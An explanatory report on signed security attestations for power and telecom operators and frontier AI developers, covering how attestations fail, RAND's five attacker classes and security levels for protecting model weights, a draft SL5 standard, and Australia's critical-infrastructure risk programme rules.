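# Security attestation for critical infrastructure operators and frontier AI developers

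## What a security attestation is and how it can fail

A security attestation is a signed statement, usually annual, in which a company declares that its security practices meet a stated requirement. The statement normally goes to a regulator, and the officer who signs it, the signatory, is accountable for it. Most companies that make these statements run critical infrastructure, such as telephone networks, electricity grids and pipelines. Lawmakers have recently begun to ask the companies that train the most capable AI models for something similar.

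Standards bodies define attestation more tightly. In Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, the word means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements, based on a decision that follows a review. The signature should therefore come after a check, and most arguments about attestation are about who made that check, how, and how long ago. According to a note in the same entry, the statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, so any penalties for a false one have to come from a law or a contract.

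In a self-assessment, the operator checks its own controls, which are specific security measures such as requiring a second login factor for administrators. In an outside assessment, an auditor or official who does not work for the operator checks them. In an attack test, specialists try to break in with the operator's permission. An assessor typically works down a list and checks whether each control is in place. A tester tries to reach an agreed target, such as the control room or the customer records, using anything that works, including things nobody thought to put on a list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that testers chain small weaknesses together and argues that this often reveals more about security than a static checklist does.

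In one standards sense recorded by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, "certification" means attestation by a third party. US regulators often use the same word for a statement that a company signs about itself, such as the annual certification that the FCC, the US communications regulator, proposed for communications companies in December 2024. A company described as "certified" may therefore not have had any outside inspection.

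NIST also lists a second meaning of "attestation" in computing, hardware attestation, in which hardware digitally signs a set of measurements that it has stored securely, and whoever requested them checks both the signature and the measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes how this can work in layers. When a machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the next program to load, usually by taking a cryptographic fingerprint of it. That program measures the operating system kernel, and each layer signs for the one above. A verifier compares the measurements with known good values and reports its assessment to whoever must decide whether to trust the machine. In one example, a server releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device requesting it has passed.

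A hardware report is useful, but it covers only the state of the machine. Even a perfect one doesn't show whether a departed engineer's account still works or whether anybody reads the alarms at night. It also has no officer vouching for it who could be fined if it is wrong.

### The parts of a regime

A signed statement does little without a regime around it, made up of a requirement, a signatory, a filing, a check and a penalty. The requirement is the text the company measures itself against. It may be a list of controls, or only a duty to have and follow a security plan (the operator's written account of its risks and the measures it takes against them). The signatory is the officer who signs the statement. The filing is the statement plus any evidence the regulator wants to see with it. The check is anything that compares the statement with the facts, before or after it is signed. The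 penalty is what the company or the signatory suffers if the statement turns out to be false.

A NIST presentation on secure software development covers similar ground with four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? The last question, which NIST puts under "surveillance", is awkward for annual regimes because a statement signed in December has to last until the following December. None of the questions covers punishment for a bad statement. A buyer who distrusts a software supplier can often switch to another, but a household can't choose a different electricity grid, so the regulator needs some other way to penalize bad statements.

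### Why regulators ask for a signature

The most obvious reason regulators use attestations is that they cannot inspect everyone. *Attestations*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the tool as a way to make firms and their senior people accountable for taking required actions, "often without our ongoing regulatory involvement". Once a firm has signed, the supervisor can move on to the next one. In AI, regulators are short of expertise as well as time. Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments struggle to build and keep the specialist staff that the work demands, or to match the private sector's pace.

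An operator knows its own security better than an outside inspector does. An inspector who visits for a week will not learn which of forty substations still runs on a controller from 1998. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, says AI companies are right to draw up their own picture of the threats they face, because they hold a good deal of context that they cannot effectively or responsibly share outside. It also warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond the company that employs the team. The operator's greater knowledge also makes its claims about its security hard to contradict. Brundage and colleagues read the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about deferring to a company in this way, in a case where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

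The remaining reason is to make senior managers personally accountable. In *Attestations*, a letter he wrote as the FCA's director of supervision, Adamson (2014) gives the aim as a "personal commitment from an approved person", so that senior managers attend to the problem. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Personal accountability for senior management* reports that the public had often complained that the FCA's predecessor might fine firms for misconduct while their senior managers rarely had to answer for it. The article also warns signatories of serious personal and professional consequences if a regulator later questions what they signed. An executive who must sign in December has a reason to start asking questions in October, and a fair part of the benefit probably comes from those questions.

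Firms told the FCA that attestations were skewing their priorities, because attention and money went to the matters being attested. Adamson replied that supervisors would weigh a firm's other problems before asking for an attestation, and that the FCA did not expect firms to build onerous new assurance processes. Using attestations more carefully doesn't remove the incentive for signatories to focus on what they sign for. The same problem applies to security, where risks outside the attestation get whatever attention and money are left.

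Adamson's letter also helps show when a signature alone is enough. The FCA may ask only for a promise to report any change in emerging risks that are unlikely to do material harm. It may ask for an undertaking to act by a certain date when the stakes are similarly low. It uses self-certification for more significant issues where it is confident that the firm can put matters right alone, and it asks for verification where it wants more than the firm's word that the work is done. It generally wants no further evidence. Even "verification" may be done by the firm's own internal audit department, which is still a self-assessment. By this reasoning, an unsupported signature suits cases where the stakes are modest or the regulator already trusts the firm to cope, so it does not suit a case where a foreign intelligence service is inside a power company's control network.

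### One operator's year

Tarnside Power, an invented company, distributes electricity to 400,000 homes. Its regulator, also invented, wants it to attest to sixty controls every year. One control requires a second login factor on every administrator account.

In January the head of security writes the plan. She lists the systems whose loss would cut off power, names the intruders she thinks are likely, and assigns each risk a security measure, an owner and a deadline. Spring and summer are spent introducing login tokens, putting a barrier between the office and control networks, and closing old accounts.

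In September her team of five carries out the self-assessment, collecting evidence for each of the sixty controls. Tarnside has 212 administrator accounts, so they check a random sample of forty, and all forty pass. Three other controls fail. The team repairs two of them within weeks. The third involves an old substation controller that cannot handle modern encryption, so they record an exception, as the rules allow, and put the controller behind a locked-down gateway. In October Tarnside pays for an attack test. The testers get into the office network in two days through a contractor's laptop but fail to cross into the control network. The team tightens contractor access.

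In November the chief operating officer, who will sign the attestation, spends an afternoon with her. He cannot check sixty controls himself, but he can ask how she knows, which answers rest on a sample, and what she would least like to show an inspector. He can also make each department head sign for a share of the controls. In December he signs the one-page filing. The plan, the evidence and the testers' report stay at Tarnside.

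Each year the regulator picks a few operators for closer questions. In February it asks Tarnside for the login settings of every administrator account as of that day. Tarnside sends the list, which shows nine accounts with no second factor. The regulator then asks who opened these accounts, when, and who knew about them.

### Four ways to fail

The answers determine what kind of failure this is. An attestation can fail to protect anyone in four ways, and Tarnside's logins can illustrate all of them.

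1. The attestation is false: the chief operating officer knew about the nine accounts in December and signed anyway.
2. The attestation is honestly mistaken: the nine accounts existed in December, but the sample missed them and nobody at Tarnside knew.
3. The attestation is out of date: every account passed in December, and an engineer opened the nine in January for a new contractor.
4. The attestation is true, but of a requirement too weak for the intruder: every account has a second factor, sent by text message, and a state's hackers inside the phone network read the codes.

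The honest mistake is easier to make than it sounds. A random sample of 40 of the 212 accounts will miss all nine bad ones about one time in seven. A penalty can't change the odds for a sample of that size, although it might persuade Tarnside to check all 212. Penalties work much better against a signatory who knows the attestation is false, provided there is a real chance that the regulator will find out.

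Lawmakers therefore tend to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, unofficially reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness condition matters because, if good faith were enough, a signatory's safest course would be to avoid finding anything out.

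An outside auditor also has to do more work to tell a lie from a mistake than to catch the mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the higher levels, auditors take less on trust, and at the top level they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

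An attestation can become outdated even when everyone involved is honest. Companies constantly adjust their AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding and letting it lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An annual signature has no such mechanism unless the regime adds one, such as a duty to file again after a major change.

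A weak requirement is the worst of the four failures because nobody has done anything wrong. The signatory is honest, an outside auditor would agree with every line, and no penalty applies, yet the intruder is still in the network. Enforcing the statement more harshly doesn't help. Someone has to change the requirement, and an attack test is one of the few checks likely to show that it needs changing. Until then, the public may well believe it has more protection than it does. Financial auditors call a closely related problem the "expectations gap". People take a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, but the auditor's task is more modest.

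### What a state would want from an AI company

A power company's attestation is about keeping intruders away from machinery, whereas an AI company's main worry is theft of its model weights. These are the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The California statute in AGORA's copy instead applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

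The weights are worth stealing because they contain the result of all the expensive steps. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids those costs and the work of finding data and engineers, and pays only to run the model, which RAND in 2024 put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, which is a considerable attraction for a government that wants to use the model in ways the developer would refuse. RAND therefore insists on planning for high-priority operations by nation-states, a threat that discussions of commercial companies often leave out.

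*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it, and that theft of such techniques could save a rival years of work. Weights are still easier to guard than know-how, because a developer can hold them on a few secured servers, whereas know-how sits in documents, conversations and people's heads. A frontier model's weights also run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply disconnect the servers. How much protection is enough depends on who the attacker is, so RAND developed a scale of five security levels, each for a stronger class of attacker.

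## Deciding which intruder the plan must withstand

No system is secure against everybody, so a claim of security means little unless it specifies the attacker. Tarnside's sixty controls might be enough against a teenager guessing passwords and nearly useless against a foreign intelligence service, but the chief operating officer would sign the same page in both cases. The head of security named the likely intruders in her plan, but the plan stayed at Tarnside.

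If operators each decide which attacker to plan for, they may choose very different ones. RAND observes that general security frameworks, including NIST's, have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, so two organisations can mean different things by robust security, which matters most where the public shares the loss. It also cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements on those sectors don't reliably protect them against foreign nations. That conclusion would be better supported if RAND had separated operators who met the requirements from those who ignored them.

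### Five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the five security levels, sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan against OC5 in their draft standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and specify the resources behind such an attack.

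| Class | Who it covers | Resources for one operation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have much less, but start inside) | SL3 |
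| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies, on standard operations | More than OC3 and less than OC5; the top nations can run over 100 a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable nations put first | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same agency can appear in more than one of them. It usually works at OC4, but moves to OC5 when its government gives one target priority over almost everything else. A rule that requires a company to withstand "nation-state attackers" is therefore vague, because the company must guess how badly the state wants to get in.

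The budgets probably understate what a state can do. An analyst might estimate that a way of taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that an agency that already has one can reuse it for very little money. The public record is also a poor guide. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, though it would be odd if the public record overstated what states can do.

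RAND describes its security levels in terms of likelihood. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions. The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. A system that thwarts most operations may still be breached if attackers keep trying. If a developer has a 95 per cent chance of defeating each standard state operation and faces twenty independent operations over a few years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

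### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways a thief could get at model weights and sorts them into nine groups. Four groups cover what most people would call hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, breaking the login system itself, and going round the main defences, for instance by finding a less protected copy. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are access to isolated networks and stray signals, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people. The methods range from cheap tools, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, to an armed break-in or a military takeover.

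RAND listed a route if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the relevant experts judged it likely, or if several experts testified that it had been used in secret. Its 32 interviewees then helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Eight routes were scored as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, although the report's introduction puts the number at about a dozen. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against any of these routes.

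Many of the other routes are open to weaker attackers too, and spending on one group of routes doesn't make up for neglecting another. Perfect software, for example, doesn't stop an attacker who bribes an engineer. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and about the weaker attackers. They agreed much less about leaked signals, suppliers, break-ins and human spies, and less about OC4 and OC5 in general. The scale is therefore least reliable for the strongest attackers, where a government would most want to rely on it.

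### How far a company can get alone

SL1 mostly requires sensible use of modern equipment and cloud services, with password rules, a second login factor and fairly regular updates. SL2 requires the same measures applied thoroughly, plus outside security reviews and weights stored only on servers. RAND found wide agreement about both levels, and many organisations already use many of the measures. But SL2 does not address insiders at all, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

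SL3 is the first level at which the plan must withstand insiders. The developer has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and those who keep access have to work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four, and at critical points the developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware, so it needs physical limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use, and supervision of everyone who goes near the weights.

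In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. For the levels in between, the best guide is a judgement about a related problem, protecting technical know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 scale for know-how extends the one for weights without replacing it. They think a company can probably reach their level 3 within a recognisable corporate structure, but might need government support for levels 4 and 5. Because weights are easier to guard than know-how, a company protecting only weights may get somewhat further on its own.

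RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers only facilities that run models after training. It proposes an SL5 site with one-way data links and mathematical proof that the most critical parts behave as specified. The operator would have to work with limited connectivity and fixed software. This makes SL5 seem more achievable than it did in 2024, at least for a developer that can accept those limits. However, the design doesn't show that a private company could build and staff the site without government support.

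RAND did not intend its lists of security measures to support attestations such as "we meet SL3". It describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the June 2024 revision of the report left that unchanged. The experts also disagreed about what the upper lists would achieve. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company can truthfully state that it has taken the SL4 measures, but an officer's signature can't establish that they would stop a state, because well-informed people disagree about that.

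### A true statement and the attackers it leaves out

Fellbank AI, an invented developer, truthfully attests that its staff use strong passwords, that every account needs a second login factor, and that it installs security patches within days.

These controls should stop nearly all OC1 attackers and many in OC2. RAND describes how the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified from 2010 to 2012, and reportedly made $5.9 million. Prompt patching would have kept them out. States also exploit easy ways in when they find them. Salt Typhoon, the China-linked group that broke into US telephone carriers, relied largely on flaws that already had patches. Still, the three controls are only a small part of the SL1 and SL2 lists they come from. Fellbank hasn't claimed, for example, to encrypt its weights or to know how many copies exist.

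At OC3, the first problem is people with authorized access. A disgruntled engineer could log in with her own strong password and second factor, from a fully patched laptop, and copy whatever her account can reach, all while every control works as attested. An outside gang might instead go through equipment that Fellbank's statement doesn't cover. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password software company, got in through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out.

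A state has many more options. It can use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. RAND cites a spyware campaign that infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. A state can steal the secret key that a login system uses to confirm users' identities, then log in as any of them without a password. It can search for a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server, or pick up signals leaking from the equipment. It can tamper with a supplier's update, in which case Fellbank's prompt patching delivers the malicious code sooner. It can also bribe or threaten an engineer, or have its own agent apply for a job.

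Fellbank's attestation stays true through all of this. A more useful version would add that the company chose these controls with OC2 attackers in mind and offers no assurance against insiders or states. Few companies would volunteer this, so regulators will probably have to require it.

### A draft standard for the strongest attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working out what it would take to close the routes that Fellbank leaves open. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the group's draft as a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that being listed doesn't imply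 endorsement. The draft has stayed at version 0.1 since March 2026, although the SL5 Task Force (2026) dates its latest update to June 4.

The draft is meant mainly for a developer close to automating AI research. Under the draft, the network where the company trains and runs its protected models has no connection to the outside world. This would ruin an ordinary online business, but such a developer would get more of its value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which helps explain the requirement. The network may join several buildings, but only over encrypted links, each with at least two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

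This network contains the weight enclaves, smaller isolated zones that hold the weights and every system that needs to read them directly. Each enclave must fit in one building. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, because all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it goes in. Researchers, and the AI models that run experiments for them, do their less restricted work in the wider network and send requests to the enclave.

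A hardware device then caps how much data can leave the enclave per second. Frontier weights are enormous and a model's answers are small, so the cap can let the answers through while making theft impractically slow. At 10 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte model would take more than six years to leak out. At a megabyte a second it would take about 23 days, so much depends on the setting, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet proposed one. A major advantage of the cap is that it works even when nobody has noticed the intruder.

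RAND's interviewees argued heatedly over limits of this kind in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and damaging. The draft takes the first view, on the stated assumption that the weights are much larger than the legitimate outputs. Even if that assumption holds, the cap does little to protect small secrets. A description of a new training technique might fit in a few kilobytes and would get out within a second.

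A company that needs to move a full set of weights between enclaves must carry it on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across distant sites. The company must also place great trust in whoever carries the drives. The draft therefore requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is inside the protected areas, and visitors, including suppliers' engineers, must be escorted at all times. The areas follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices.

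Suitable chips are a harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer it is plugged into. The chip would control which parts of its memory that computer can read, refuse unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with other chips, resist physical tampering, and produce a hardware attestation of its state. They report that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the memory protection and code checks still depend on the host computer's processor, and that commercial manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to leak the weights. Chipmakers have to design such features in before manufacture, so a developer that wants them in 2029 needs to negotiate with chipmakers now. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether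 the chips will arrive in time.

### Whether a company can vet its own staff

The most important open question for attestation is whether a private employer can vet people well enough for any of this to work. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

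A private employer can use only the sources the law opens to it, so it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's former business partner works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how far a company may monitor staff under California and Illinois law, or how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, and think developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation to do better.

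They present the matter as unresolved, but their own description of the attacker suggests that private screening is inadequate against OC5 without government help, though it may well be good enough against criminals and ordinary industrial spies. An OC5 operation, with years to spend and up to $1 billion, can prepare a candidate whose record does not yet contain anything for a check to find. It can also wait until an honest employee has passed every check and then threaten his family. The two-person rule helps because the state must recruit or deceive two people, but both of them passed the same vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the levels, takes the case for public involvement further and proposes a national effort to reach the top one.

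Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, so the draft requires companies to quarantine and screen outside data while research continues. The drafters are also not certain that even two encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from the best-equipped states.

The draft borrows the idea of secure rooms from government practice, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that their construction meets the rules. In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and leave the question open. Either official would be certifying rooms that their own company built and paid for, and may not be cleared to know the methods of the attacker the rooms must withstand.

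## Writing the requirement that the operator certifies

After deciding which intruder an operator must plan for, a regulator has to write the requirement that the officer certifies. It can require the operator to have and follow a security plan, to implement listed controls, or to achieve a stated result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish the same three kinds of rule by whether the government steps in while a firm is planning, while it is acting, or once the results are in. They call plan-based rules management-based regulation, and they studied them in food safety, chemical plants and pollution control.

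An officer who signs for a plan can easily know that it exists and that the board approved it. It is harder for him to know whether staff followed it all year, and he mostly has to trust the people who wrote it on whether it is any good. A checker can see whether the plan covers the required topics and whether the operator does what it promised. But if she thinks the plan is poor, she has to argue with people who know the network far better than she does. A legal duty to deal with "material risks" still applies when attacks change, but the plan itself can be years out of date.

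When the requirement lists specific controls, the officer can ask for evidence of each one, and two competent checkers looking at the same login settings should usually agree on whether they comply. The US defence department, for example, gives many of its contractors a list of 110 requirements. But lists become outdated, because they reflect what the drafters knew about attacks when they wrote them. Coglianese and Lazer add that firms told to use a particular technology have little reason to look for a better one.

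A list of controls also needs a firm scope. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains many specific controls, but they protect only "covered models", and each developer sets the capability thresholds for coverage. A developer could therefore implement every control without applying any of them to its newest model.

A requirement to certify a result, such as "no intruder entered our network this year", hardly goes out of date, but the officer can't know whether the statement is true, since the best intruders stay hidden for years. A checker can disprove it by finding an intruder, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is true. Narrower results are easier to test if someone can measure them on a particular day.

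### One router under four clauses

Suppose Tarnside Power has a router at a rural depot that connects directly to the internet. In June the manufacturer announced a flaw that lets a stranger take control of the router, and released a patch the same day. By December nobody at Tarnside has installed the patch, and the chief operating officer is about to sign one of these clauses.

| Requirement | What he signs | Can it be true while the router is open? |
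|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Tarnside has and follows a written plan that reduces material risks so far as reasonably practicable." | Yes, if the plan allows the delay |
| Listed control | "Tarnside installs every security patch on internet-facing equipment within 14 days of release." | No, but yes if the manufacturer never issued a patch |
| Broad result | "No intruder entered Tarnside's network this year." | Yes, if nobody has used the flaw |
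| Measured result | "Today, no Tarnside equipment reachable from the internet has a flaw that has been public for more than 14 days." | No |

A plan can allow the delay for ordinary reasons. Tarnside might update depot equipment every spring, when crews can spare the connection, class the depot as low risk, or let the network manager approve exceptions. The head of security has a good reason not to promise patches within 14 days. Tarnside has to follow its own plan, so the officer could not truthfully sign if the plan made that promise.

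The patching clause doesn't address old equipment that no longer receives patches. If the manufacturer stopped supporting that model in 2019, there is no patch to install, so Tarnside complies fully even though intruders can easily get in. A drafter who anticipates this problem can require operators to disconnect unsupported equipment.

Because the clause requires a measured result, Tarnside can patch the router, replace it or unplug it. The regulator can check from its own office by scanning the Tarnside internet addresses it knows about. If the officer has never heard of the depot router, he may still sign a false certification, but the scan could expose the mistake within hours. The clause covers only one day, so the regulator should choose the day without warning. The clause also doesn't address flaws that only the intruder knows about.

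### When a plan is the better requirement

Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a government should require results, methods or plans depends on how easily it can measure results and how alike the regulated firms are. It can require results when they are easy to measure, and prescribe methods when firms are alike and their technology is stable. Requiring plans makes most sense when results are hard to measure and firms differ, because each firm then knows things about its own risks that a regulator could not write into a general rule.

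Critical infrastructure as a whole fits that description, because nobody can count the attacks that good security prevented, and a water company has little in common with an electricity market operator. The router doesn't fit it, since known flaws are easy to measure and the same few models are used everywhere. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this by suggesting that regulators can analyse parts of a problem separately. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, required meat plants to write their own safety plans but also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. So even if there is a good case for security plans in general, it doesn't justify leaving patching to the plan.

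Coglianese and Lazer also give a simple model of what a firm will do. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the measures cost the firm more than they save it. The expected penalty is P1 for not planning and P2 for planning but not acting. Once the plan is finished, C is already spent, so a firm that cares only about money acts if M is greater than −P2. If planning tends to reveal savings, a duty to plan may be enough. If it tends to reveal expensive repairs, the government has to enforce both the planning and the repairs. Coglianese and Lazer think this second case is probably the most common.

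Enforcing only the repairs can discourage firms from planning. In their example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a $1 million saving, so planning is worth $100,000 to it before costs. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will use the findings to force a $2 million repair that brings the firm no benefit, planning is worth minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do it.

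A mandatory plan doesn't fully solve this, because an operator can leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find for themselves. The main reason for letting the operator write the plan was its private knowledge, but it has a motive to withhold the most useful part.

### How plan-based rules have worked

Coglianese and Lazer's most encouraging evidence comes from Massachusetts, which requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they had identified. The figure is self-reported, and implementing "at least some" projects is a low bar. The law is also aimed at changes that make economic sense for the firm, whereas much security spending protects customers and neighbours rather than the company that pays for it.

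Food safety is a less encouraging precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year and usually looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply with it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. A security regulator would probably have the same difficulty reviewing operators' plans.

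Later research has not settled the matter. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) found relatively few empirical studies and surprisingly little effort to draw them together. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Starobin, 2020) used the research available by then to set out when such rules are likely to work.

The evidence is thinner still for infrastructure security. Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 330 industrial security professionals by the training company SANS. Regulated sites reported about as many incidents as other sites but half the financial losses and safety impacts. This is some evidence for regulation in general, though regulated sites may also be better funded, and the result doesn't show whether plans or lists work better.

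### Why NIST's framework is hard to sign for

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, describes outcomes, such as knowing what equipment the organisation owns, rather than specific controls. Each organisation decides how to achieve these outcomes and how far to go. For software, the outcome is roughly that the organisation maintains, replaces and removes it in proportion to the risk.

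These outcomes come without a threshold or a date, so they are not measured results. Tarnside could decide that a rural depot poses little risk and that patching its router once a year is proportionate. An officer who signs "we follow the NIST framework" is mostly certifying that the company has worked through a set of questions. NIST made the framework flexible so that organisations of every size could use it, which is sensible in a management tool. A regulator that wants attestations against it has to specify which systems count, what level is good enough, when they must reach it, and what evidence would prove that they have.

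Under Australia's newest rules, operators may choose from five frameworks, including NIST's, according to *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Corrs. An operator that prefers a framework outside the five must show that it is equivalent to one of three specified frameworks, which don't include NIST's. Corrs gives no reason for the exclusion, but the three permitted benchmarks all grade organisations by level, which makes comparison easier.

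### Australia's board-approved programmes

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act began in 2018 to help the government learn who owned and controlled important assets. According to the ANAO, the national auditor, amendments in 2021 extended it from four to 22 classes of asset, and amendments in 2022 added a duty to adopt and maintain a risk management programme. The programme is a security plan that also covers floods, suppliers and staff. The operator has to identify material risks and minimise or eliminate them so far as reasonably practicable.

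The detailed rules took effect in February 2023. Operators had six months to adopt a programme and 18 months to meet a recognised cybersecurity standard, according to Mallesons' *The risk management program rules under the SOCI Act*. The attestation is an annual report that the board must approve, due within 90 days of the end of the financial year. The Strategist's *Building a risk management program for critical infrastructure* describes the report as an assessment of how effective and mature the operator's measures are, with the first due between June and September 2024.

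Thales, a defence and technology company, estimates that a well-prepared board member needs 15 to 30 minutes to complete the form, although collecting the information beforehand can take months. The regulator can't learn much about a single device, such as a router, from a form that short.

As the first reports fell due, the Department of Home Affairs confirmed that it was turning towards compliance and audits, according to Clayton Utz's *Risky business*. The department does not appear to have published the findings of its audits of operators, so the public can't check the boards' statements against them. The ANAO had earlier audited the department itself, before the programme rules took effect. InnovationAus reports that the department had not finalised 15 of the 22 policy and procedure documents supporting its compliance work.

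The Office of Impact Analysis' *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026), which sets out the government's case for stricter rules, counts 627 programme records in the nine highest-risk asset classes as of February 2026. It notes that this total omits operators that should have filed an attestation and did not, but doesn't give their number. Finding out who has failed to file is about the easiest check a regulator can make, and publishing the figure would be a useful start.

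Slay's review, commissioned by the government, drew on 50 written submissions and meetings with more than 600 people. In live polls, 118 of 230 respondents found their obligations unclear, and 177 of 217 had problems with the definitions. Most thought the penalties ineffective, and one comment was that it was "easier to pay a fine than comply". Participants credited the Act with making boards more aware of weaknesses, though some complained that boards didn't care about compliance. These are opinions, mostly from people the Act regulates, not measurements of security. Slay recommended real enforcement of penalties and asked the government to consider involving a qualified outside expert in the boards' self-attestation.

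The comment about fines is plausible. Corrs puts the general maximum penalty for a company that fails to maintain or comply with its programme at A$330,000. Suppose replacing old routers would cost an operator A$2 million and save it A$500,000, so M is minus A$1.5 million. Even if the operator were certain to pay the maximum penalty once, it would save money by keeping the old routers. Repeated penalties or bad publicity could change that, and Slay notes that the regulator can order an operator to correct a serious deficiency in its programme.

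### The stricter rules of June 2026

The government considered but rejected relying on better guidance. The Office of Impact Analysis document argues that voluntary measures would not produce "consistent, enforceable or auditable improvements". New rules began on 10 June 2026 for the nine asset classes, which include electricity, gas, water and freight. Existing operators have until June 2027 to deal with newly specified risks and until June 2028 for the remaining measures, according to the regulator's factsheet, CISC's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*.

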